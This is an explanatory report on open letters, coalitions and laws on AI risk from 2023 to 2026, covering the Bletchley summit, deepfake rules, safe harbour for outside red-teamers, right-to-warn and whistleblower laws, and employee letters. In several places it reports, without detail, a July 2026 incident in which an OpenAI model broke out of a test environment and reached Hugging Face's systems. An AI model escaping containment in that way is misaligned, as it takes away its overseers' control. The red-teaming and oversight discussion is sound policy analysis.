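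The unions made the coalition much larger than any group academics could have formed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists among the signers the main American federation, with 12.5 million members, and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million in 167 countries and territories. These totals overlap because national federations belong to international ones, and the signatures reflect the views of union leaders rather than any action by members. Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, as did two former government advisers: Tabitha Goldstaub, who once chaired the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been interim chair of an advisory board on data ethics until ministers disbanded it that September.

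The complaint about the guest list was well founded about unions. FE News reported that neither the TUC nor other union bodies had been invited. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, called this "shameful", although she also thought AI could improve many people's work if unions were involved in introducing it. According to Davenport, the Biden administration had included unions in its own AI summit.

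Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal for the summit's agenda had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". The government had added subjects such as misinformation after hearing objections over the summer, but he thought the summit was still largely about "models that don't exist yet".

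Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, also published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* just before the summit. It dealt with a different question, whether companies should make their AI models openly available for others to study and adapt. Its page now shows 1,821 signatures. The signers want openness to be "a global priority", a phrase that also appears in the extinction statement. They do not deny that AI could do "society-scale harm", but they call the idea that only tight corporate control of the models can prevent it "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

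Mozilla and its co-signers admit that people can abuse open models, but argue that people can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. On 8 November, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, summarised for a parliamentary committee the opposing argument that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities is "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can take it back. The comparison with closed models doesn't really answer this, since a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

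The coalition was also unusual in that Buolamwini, Birhane and Kak signed alongside Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Businesses that release or fund open models had an obvious interest in a text that warned against rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation". Kak had spent the spring asking for strict legal duties on developers, so she and the investors probably had different regulations in mind. The signers acknowledged "sometimes divergent" views, including on how to release open models.

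Kak was also one of the few civil society representatives at Bletchley. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she warned government leaders and company executives that they risked entrenching the dominance of "a handful of private actors". She focused on the data, computing power and money that a few companies had accumulated, and did not dwell on extinction or bias.

Seven organisations and five individuals who took part in the summit then issued a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published. They called on governments to regulate "the full range of risks", including those already affecting the public, and their demands were more specific than those in the earlier summit letter. They wanted governments first to enforce the laws that already apply to AI, and then to require independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, make companies legally liable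 when things go wrong, and give regulators the power to punish them. The signers wanted these measures to be compulsory, and pointed to cars, aircraft and medicine as industries where safety rules had not prevented innovation. They also wanted AI safety research to be independent of the industry and to study systems in use as well as in the laboratory.

The signers included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, alongside the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its support makes sense because independent testing and legal liability are useful both against a system that helps someone to engineer a pandemic and against one that wrongly cuts off a person's benefits. The signers called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks. The unions had made a similar point, but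 the summit participants named the laws and institutions that would address both kinds of harm.

One think tank among twelve signers is only weak evidence of agreement between the camps. The participants warned that they were "a limited few" and could not represent everyone affected by AI, especially outside the richer countries. The statements also came from fewer separate groups than their number suggests, because some people were involved in several. Nelson and Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, signed the FAccT, Mozilla and Bletchley statements, and Gebru contributed to both of the spring texts before she signed FAccT's.

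### The government's response

The government does not seem to have published a reply to the unions' letter, but it had already given some reasons for its choices. Earlier in October, Clifford had announced that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, Verdict reported. A post on the LSE blog quotes the official explanation that the summit would bring together a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". In a speech on 26 October, covered by Computer Weekly, Sunak said that existential risk was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify the focus.

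The closest thing to an answer came on 8 November, when Clifford and a senior official, Emran Mian, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, recorded in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Labour MP Dawn Butler said that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that the supposed split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about existential risk was "massively oversold". He said that the civil society groups at the summit had not all been on one side and that the companies also worked on bias.

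Clifford denied that the summit had excluded bias. One of its roundtables had opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. But he also told the committee that countries still disagreed about whether bias and discrimination should count as safety issues.

This evidence partly answers the complaint about the agenda but does little to answer the one about the guest list, since neither man mentioned unions or the letter. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, came closer to addressing the guest list the next day, when she told MPs that "not everybody could be engaged and attend" a two-day event (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). But she was answering a question about the creative industries, for which ministers had held separate roundtables beforehand.

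The government and the summit participants both objected to AI companies "marking their own homework", as Sunak put it at his closing press conference. Sunak's solution was an agreement that nine companies would let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford conceded to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The participants had asked for enforceable rules, but the government had just announced a legislative programme without an AI bill. Mian told the committee that existing regulators seemed to have the powers they needed. Its Conservative chair, Greg Clark, found it hard to believe that not one of them needed any change.

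In February 2024 the TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, was still complaining that American unions had been central to AI policy while British ones "have been marginalised along with broader civil society" (TUC 2024). The TUC had set up a taskforce of lawyers, technologists and others in September 2023, and now planned to publish its own AI and Employment Bill and lobby Parliament to adopt it.

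## Early joint letters on specific demands, 2023–2024

Five days before Britain's unions wrote to Rishi Sunak, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute sent eight members of the US Congress a joint letter asking for one law to deal with both discrimination and loss of control. Three more letters came out in February and March 2024. One asked for laws against deepfakes, one asked AI companies not to punish outside researchers who test their models, and one asked world leaders to act on AI along with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The demands about deepfakes and outside testing are narrow enough that people could support them for very different reasons, so such demands would plausibly attract both camps more easily than a list of dangers would.

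### One licence for both kinds of harm

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to require companies to get a federal licence before deploying an advanced AI system. Independent evaluators would check the system for bias, discrimination and behavioural manipulation, and also for loss of control and how much it could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The developer would then have to show that the system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A new agency, similar to the one that regulates car safety, would run the scheme. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed something like it.

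The two organisations told Congress to reject the "false choice" between addressing AI's documented harms and preventing possible catastrophes. Their licence avoids that choice on paper, since one inspection can test for both. But the scheme applied the strictest scrutiny to the most capable models. It also covered high-risk uses of narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. Much of the discrimination that the present-harm camp documents comes from fairly simple systems of this kind, such as those that rank job applicants, and an agency with limited staff would still have to decide how much time to spend on them.

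Some in the present-harm camp already distrusted licensing. In May 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Verge that it could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", a phrase she and her co-signers had used about the EU's AI Act a month earlier. She expected companies to point to their licences and carry on as before, without "any real liability when these systems go wrong". The October letter partly addresses her concern, because it calls for developers to prove their case to independent evaluators and for regulation to continue after systems are released. However, it does not mention liability, her main point, even though the Future of Life Institute had asked for it in the pause letter.

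Only the two organisations signed, so we can't tell from the letter whether individuals from either camp would have supported it. The youth group, now called Encode, later gathered 150 established figures behind a campaign called AI 2030, including Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Maya Wiley, who leads a large coalition of American civil rights groups. Encode could evidently reach people in both camps, but their support for that campaign is little evidence of their views on licensing. Congress passed no licensing law before its term ended in January 2025.

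### Deepfakes

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, organised a letter about a harm that was already common. He published *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) on 21 February. It covers AI-made voices, images and videos that a reasonable person would mistake for real and that are either non-consensual or grossly misleading. The signers asked governments to:

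- criminalise deepfake child pornography completely, even when the children are fictional
- punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them
- make software developers and distributors prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around

The demand on developers resembles what the AI Now Institute and others had wanted from the AI Act. It would be hardest on companies that release open models, since users can often remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

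Critch kept these demands separate from the arguments for them, and noted that signers might not share all the same reasons. The reasons he listed below the demands concerned pornography, in which 99% of the people targeted were women, along with fraud, elections and performers' livelihoods. The letter does not mention extinction, though its introduction warns that AI could do "significant harm to humanity".

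Verdict counted more than 300 signers at the launch. Tong (2024), in *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter*, reported over 400 that morning, and the total later reached 1,655. The website displays each signature immediately and asks signers to check one another afterwards, so some names may be unverified. The company that runs the website gets its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of extinction-risk research.

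Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed, as did researchers at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* also lists as signers Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Both are critics of the technology industry, but neither is an AI ethics scholar. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League is one, and Verdict listed her among the prominent supporters. But Tong updated the Reuters story because Buolamwini's name had been removed from the list after publication. Tong gave no reason, and it may have been a simple mistake, but the letter lost its best-known name from the present-harm camp on the first day.

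In May 2025 the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. The act meets part of the demand for criminal penalties, but it places no duty on the developers whose software makes the images.

### Protection for outside testers

On 5 March 2024 researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford published a letter to AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the image generator Midjourney. It concerned a problem that researchers in both camps can run into. To find out whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse or instructions for a nerve agent, a researcher has to try to make it do so. Either test may break the company's terms of service, which allow it to close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and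 Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, reported that companies had already suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal.

The letter's signatories asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not sue people who test their models in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts. In a post of the same title for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the organisers explained that several companies already made such promises to security researchers, but only for traditional problems such as break-ins to user accounts.

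A criminal could try to use the legal promise by claiming to be doing research. The organisers answered that it would cover only people who had obeyed the law and the reporting rules, and who could justify their actions in court afterwards. They admitted that protecting researchers' accounts was harder, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone during testing. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

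The demand suits both camps unusually well. Longpre and colleagues justified it by pointing to harms from bias, hate speech and leaks of private data to weapons of mass destruction. On more severe risks, they cited work by Dan Hendrycks, the organiser of the extinction statement. Supporters did not have to rank these dangers, because the same promise would protect research on all of them.

Still, the signers named in the press came mostly from the present-harm side. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) named the journalist Julia Angwin, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both signed the FAccT statement. Mearian, writing for Computerworld, named Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. None of them works mainly on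 catastrophic risk. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), one of whose members helped write the letter, explained its support in *Safe harbor letter* partly by citing the Algorithmic Justice League's work on rewards for people who report harmful algorithms. The list of signers grew from just over 100 names to about 350 by June, so it may well include people from the catastrophic-risk camp whom reporters did not mention.

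Shayne Longpre, one of the organisers, presented the proposal that October at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Longpre (2024) called the letter "an easy lift" and said that many in the audience had connections to the leading labs, whereas less well-connected researchers feared losing their accounts or job prospects. If that is right, many catastrophic-risk researchers had less to gain from the letter, because they could already get permission. In a separate letter that June, lab employees raised their own fears about speaking up.

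The organisers won one concession before publication. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the organisers still found the scope unclear. In August 2024 the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported a petition to exempt AI researchers from an anti-hacking section of US copyright law. Its *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) to the US Copyright Office cited the number of signers as evidence of "broad marketplace concern". The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the office, refused the exemption. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the final rule clarified, as the council had sought, that these research techniques do not violate the section.

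Progress with the companies was slower. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that few of them actively protected outside researchers. A month later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) again asked for such protections. It also proposed a shared reporting process, because researchers who found a flaw often told only one of the affected companies, or nobody.

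In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. But Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its testing network and assigns their work. The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended both kinds of safe harbour, and pointed out that developers could promise most of this by contract without waiting for a law.

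The EU's final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice made independent external evaluation mandatory, although drafters had discussed dropping it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, so the requirement binds only the companies that sign it. Schaake and Bengio were among the chairs who drafted its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Mandatory testing goes further than the letter in one respect, since the company can't decline it, but it doesn't protect every competent researcher who decides to examine a model.

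### The Elders' list of threats

A week before the deepfake letter, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on four threats to humanity. AI received the least attention. The signers wanted governments to finance clean energy, restart arms control talks and agree a pandemic treaty, but on AI they asked governments only to "start to build the global governance needed" and wrote that nobody yet knew how significant its risks would be. They urged leaders to deal with "both current concerns and long-term risks" but did not mention discrimination, surveillance or any other harm that AI already causes.

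The Elders and the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* had more than 130 signers at its launch, according to Duncan (2024) in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*, and now has 2,672. The Elders (2024) published a selection of the names, in which the catastrophic-risk camp is well represented, with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Tallinn. It also includes human rights campaigners such as Shirin Ebadi and Denis Mukwege, both Nobel Peace Prize winners, and the climate activist Vanessa Nakate. These campaigners care about present suffering but are not known for work on AI, and the selection contains no AI ethics scholars.

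It is hard to say whether leaders took the longer view. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they had begun negotiating it before the letter.

### Narrow demands compared with lists of dangers

The signatures offer little evidence that narrow demands attract both camps more readily. Each of the two narrow letters seems to have drawn its best-known signatories mainly from one side. Critch's had Bengio and Russell but lost Buolamwini, while the safe-harbour letter had Raji and Venkatasubramanian but no equally prominent name from the catastrophic-risk camp. The 2023 FAccT statement made no specific demands, yet both Buolamwini and Critch signed it. However, the statement by participants in the Bletchley summit did make specific demands, and it brought together the AI Now Institute and a think tank that works on extreme risks.

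Who organises a letter may matter as much as what it demands. People tend to invite colleagues they know and to trust a text from their own field, and Critch's letter appeared on a website that a funder of extinction research pays for. A fair test would need the same organisers to offer the same people both a narrow text and a broad one, which nobody did here. The Elders' letter is a particularly poor comparison because three of the four threats it covers are not about AI, so an AI ethics scholar might have ignored it for reasons unrelated to the split between the camps.

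The signature totals don't settle the matter either. The Elders' letter has more than seven times as many signatures as the safe-harbour letter had by June 2024, but it had former presidents and eight Nobel Peace Prize winners to publicise it, and it asked nothing of any particular company. The safe-harbour organisers could at least check whether each company had done what they wanted, and OpenAI had gone some way towards meeting their demands before the letter was public.

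## The 2024 "right to warn" letter by AI company employees

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protection for people inside AI companies, as the safe-harbour letter had in March for outsiders who test AI models. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signers wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively.

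Two things kept employees quiet. Broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company, which might itself be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers. For example, an engineer who told a regulator that a company had skipped some safety tests before releasing a model would probably have had no protection if no law required the tests.

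### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they have already earned. Companies would have to change their contracts and stop relying on those that former staff had already signed.
2. A company will provide an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. The anonymity has to be verifiable, so a promise not to look up the sender would not be enough.
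3. A company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take their concerns to the public, provided they protect trade secrets. Managers would have to put up with staff contradicting them in the press.
4. A company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle goes furthest. The signers accept that employees should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, but want them to remain free to go public until then. That would give a secretive company a good reason to set up the process quickly. However, the signers don't say who should judge whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide. The employee might be mistaken, or might publish details that help someone misuse a model. The signers say only that people should avoid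 releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

All four principles are also voluntary. The signers asked for promises from companies that they said the public could not rely on to share information.

### From inequality to extinction

The letter lists the dangers in one sentence, from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" through manipulation and misinformation to loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". With the words "further" and "existing", the signers accept one of the present-harm camp's main points, that AI adds to an injustice people already suffer. "Potentially" makes the claim about extinction easier for doubters to accept. The signers do not say which danger is more likely or worse, and other statements list dangers the same way. However, the letter's list is vague about present harms and does not mention discrimination, surveillance or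 exploited workers.

The principles refer only to "risk-related concerns", which the signers leave undefined. They can do so because they demand procedures that, like the safe harbour for outside testers, work for any danger. An employee who finds that a model marks down women's job applications needs the same things as one who finds that it can help someone grow a dangerous virus: a contract that lets them speak, somebody competent to tell, and protection from dismissal. Unlike a pause or a licence, a right to speak doesn't require anyone to decide which systems are dangerous enough to be covered, a question on which the two camps would probably disagree.

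Supporting the 2024 "right to warn" letter requires agreeing that insiders know things outsiders don't, and that companies may punish them for talking. The present-harm camp had its own reasons to believe this. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*; she said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed her co-author Margaret Mitchell two months later. The letter's signers acknowledge that they "are not the first to encounter or speak about these issues", but they name no predecessors.

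### Who signed

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

The current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and reports of 16 signers include them.

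The signers do not seem to have come from both camps. All three endorsers had signed the extinction statement, and the seven named employees had worked mainly on AI safety or closely related questions. None of them is an AI ethics scholar. The six anonymous signers could have worked in any part of the companies. Only current and former employees could sign, so the absence of academic ethics researchers is not evidence of what they thought of the demand.

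### OpenAI's exit agreements

The first principle came out of a dispute at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had left the company earlier in 2024 with nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake he had already earned. He risked losing it because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May.

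OpenAI had therefore conceded in the best-known case before the letter came out. The signers wanted every advanced AI company to make a commitment beforehand, so that the next person would not need a journalist's help. TIME reported that their unpaid lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, called employees "an important line of safety defense".

An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles in that statement. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

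### California's law

California's legislators took up the letter almost at once. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on the most expensive AI models, was written for a hearing on 18 June 2024. It opened with the letter's first three paragraphs, which cover the full range of dangers the letter describes. A page later, the committee mentioned only the last of these, human extinction, when it praised the bill as a strong framework for oversight. The bill dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. It would have protected employees who told the state's attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's rules, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

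Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and its whistleblower section took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025). The law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not use contracts or threats to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Those with revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

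This meets part of the first two principles. But the section doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, so it leaves out most of the last two.

The law also covers far fewer dangers than the letter. It requires a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would seemingly not be enough. Entrenched inequality and misinformation, the first dangers listed in the letter, do not qualify.

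Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, concerns like hers would hardly count as catastrophic under SB 53. California law would protect an employee who raised such concerns only if the concerns also pointed to a breach of the law.

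SB 53 has, however, made it easier to report lawbreaking. The act makes it illegal for a developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or ignore its own published safety rules, so any employee can now report either. LawAI considers this the act's major success. But only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and LawAI expects that the courts may have to decide which employees qualify.

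Early drafts also protected contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators removed that protection late in the process. Companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, so the change excludes some of the people most likely to find it. It also excludes contractors who label training data, whose treatment the present-harm camp has long criticised. Many of them work abroad, however, where California's employment law would not cover them anyway.

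The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, and once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The threat of such a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, thought the protections too weak as written but said that a generous reading by the state could make them strong enough.

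SB 53 had support from civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Although this coalition was broad, the law's whistleblower section mostly serves the concerns of the catastrophic-risk camp. The section may also cover few companies. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two developers above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough to have to provide the anonymous channel.

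*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California was still putting the act into practice in November 2026. The attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of employees' reports in January 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether anyone has used the new protections.

### Congress and the European Union

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would come closer to what the signers wanted. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. Like the letter, his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that protection is needed because restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from speaking to the government. It also reports support from 22 groups. The House version would also protect contractors and people who have left their jobs,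 according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had warned the government beforehand might have had no protection, because it was unclear whether the danger was illegal. The federal bill would not require the danger to be illegal. Many present harms would still be hard to fit under its definition of danger. A biased loan decision, for example, may ruin someone's finances without endangering public health or safety.

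The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers had not agreed on a final law.

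A third proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would protect whistleblowers but also override certain state AI laws, as DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains. In July they formally introduced one part of it, on audits and transparency reports, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

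The European Union covers more kinds of harm, but protects only people who report breaches of the law. Its AI Office runs an anonymous online inbox for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page mentions dangers to fundamental rights as well as to health. The inbox resembles the letter's second principle, but the regulator runs it, so employees don't have to trust their employer's system. Until 2 August 2026, they had to rely mainly on the inbox's confidentiality, because EU law did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. EU law now protects them, including contractors and suppliers, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to apply it.

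AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the protection applies only to people whose contracts fall under EU law, so most OpenAI staff in San Francisco could send a report but could not count on being protected. The EU has also postponed the duties on many high-risk AI systems, including software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, an employee who finds that such software discriminates cannot report a breach of those duties, though the software may break other laws.

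Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and has co-written several of these criticisms, was still worried in the autumn. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that a new round of firings at OpenAI showed the danger of leaving safety to the companies.

### The employee letters of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. Employees at both companies published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse as well. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on 27 February, most of them from Google, and the total later approached 1,000.

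The letter by Google and OpenAI employees demanded limits on what companies may do with AI, whereas the right-to-warn letter had asked only for freedom to speak. Surveillance is a long-standing concern of the present-harm camp, and people in either camp may fear weapons that kill without human oversight. The signers did not need to take a view on extinction. They believed that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes them as saying that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The Center for AI Safety had similarly hoped to create common knowledge among experts, but these signers were trying to influence a particular negotiation.

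Senior people were harder to persuade. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who campaigned against a military deal recalls asking many people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to act, and "nearly all declined". In April, more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked the company's chief executive to refuse all classified military work. They warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. A right to warn would not help in those cases, since employees cannot report uses they don't know about.

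By July, the heads of the companies were signing too. *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Its signers fear that automated AI development could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and say that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. According to the text reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to slow that development deliberately, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

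That made it fairly easy for executives to sign. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Sam Altman had called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

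The list had 1,134 signers on the first day and 1,324 a few days later. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the first day's list, which has 867 names and 267 anonymous signers. Almost a quarter withheld their names, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had signed the same text. Nearly half of the 2024 letter's signers had withheld theirs. Some of the 267 may simply have wanted privacy, but the figure suggests that speaking openly about risk still felt unsafe to a fair number of employees.

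That September, lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI responded to the request in a letter to the labs, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development themselves, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

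## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

Unlike the employees' letters, which went to AI companies and the US government, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* addressed all governments and gave them just over fifteen months to agree on prohibitions for AI.

Three organisations led the campaign. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, researches major AI risks and advises governments on them. The Future Society, another non-profit, works on AI governance. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, does technical research on keeping powerful systems beneficial. CeSIA and CHAI belong to the catastrophic-risk camp, while The Future Society is harder to classify.

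Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signers, including nine former heads of state or ministers. The website now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations. These totals are far smaller than the pause letter's 27,565, but the organisers invited only people and groups "of significant standing or achievement" and reviewed each name before publishing it.

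The supporting organisations are a mixed group. PauseAI signed, and so did Connected by Data, which had helped to coordinate the unions' letter to Rishi Sunak. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed.

The signed text has four short paragraphs. It begins with risks that more capable AI could make worse: engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". The next paragraph warns that humans may find it increasingly hard to keep control. The signers then ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text doesn't mention extinction, discrimination or surveillance, though the last two would presumably count as human rights violations.

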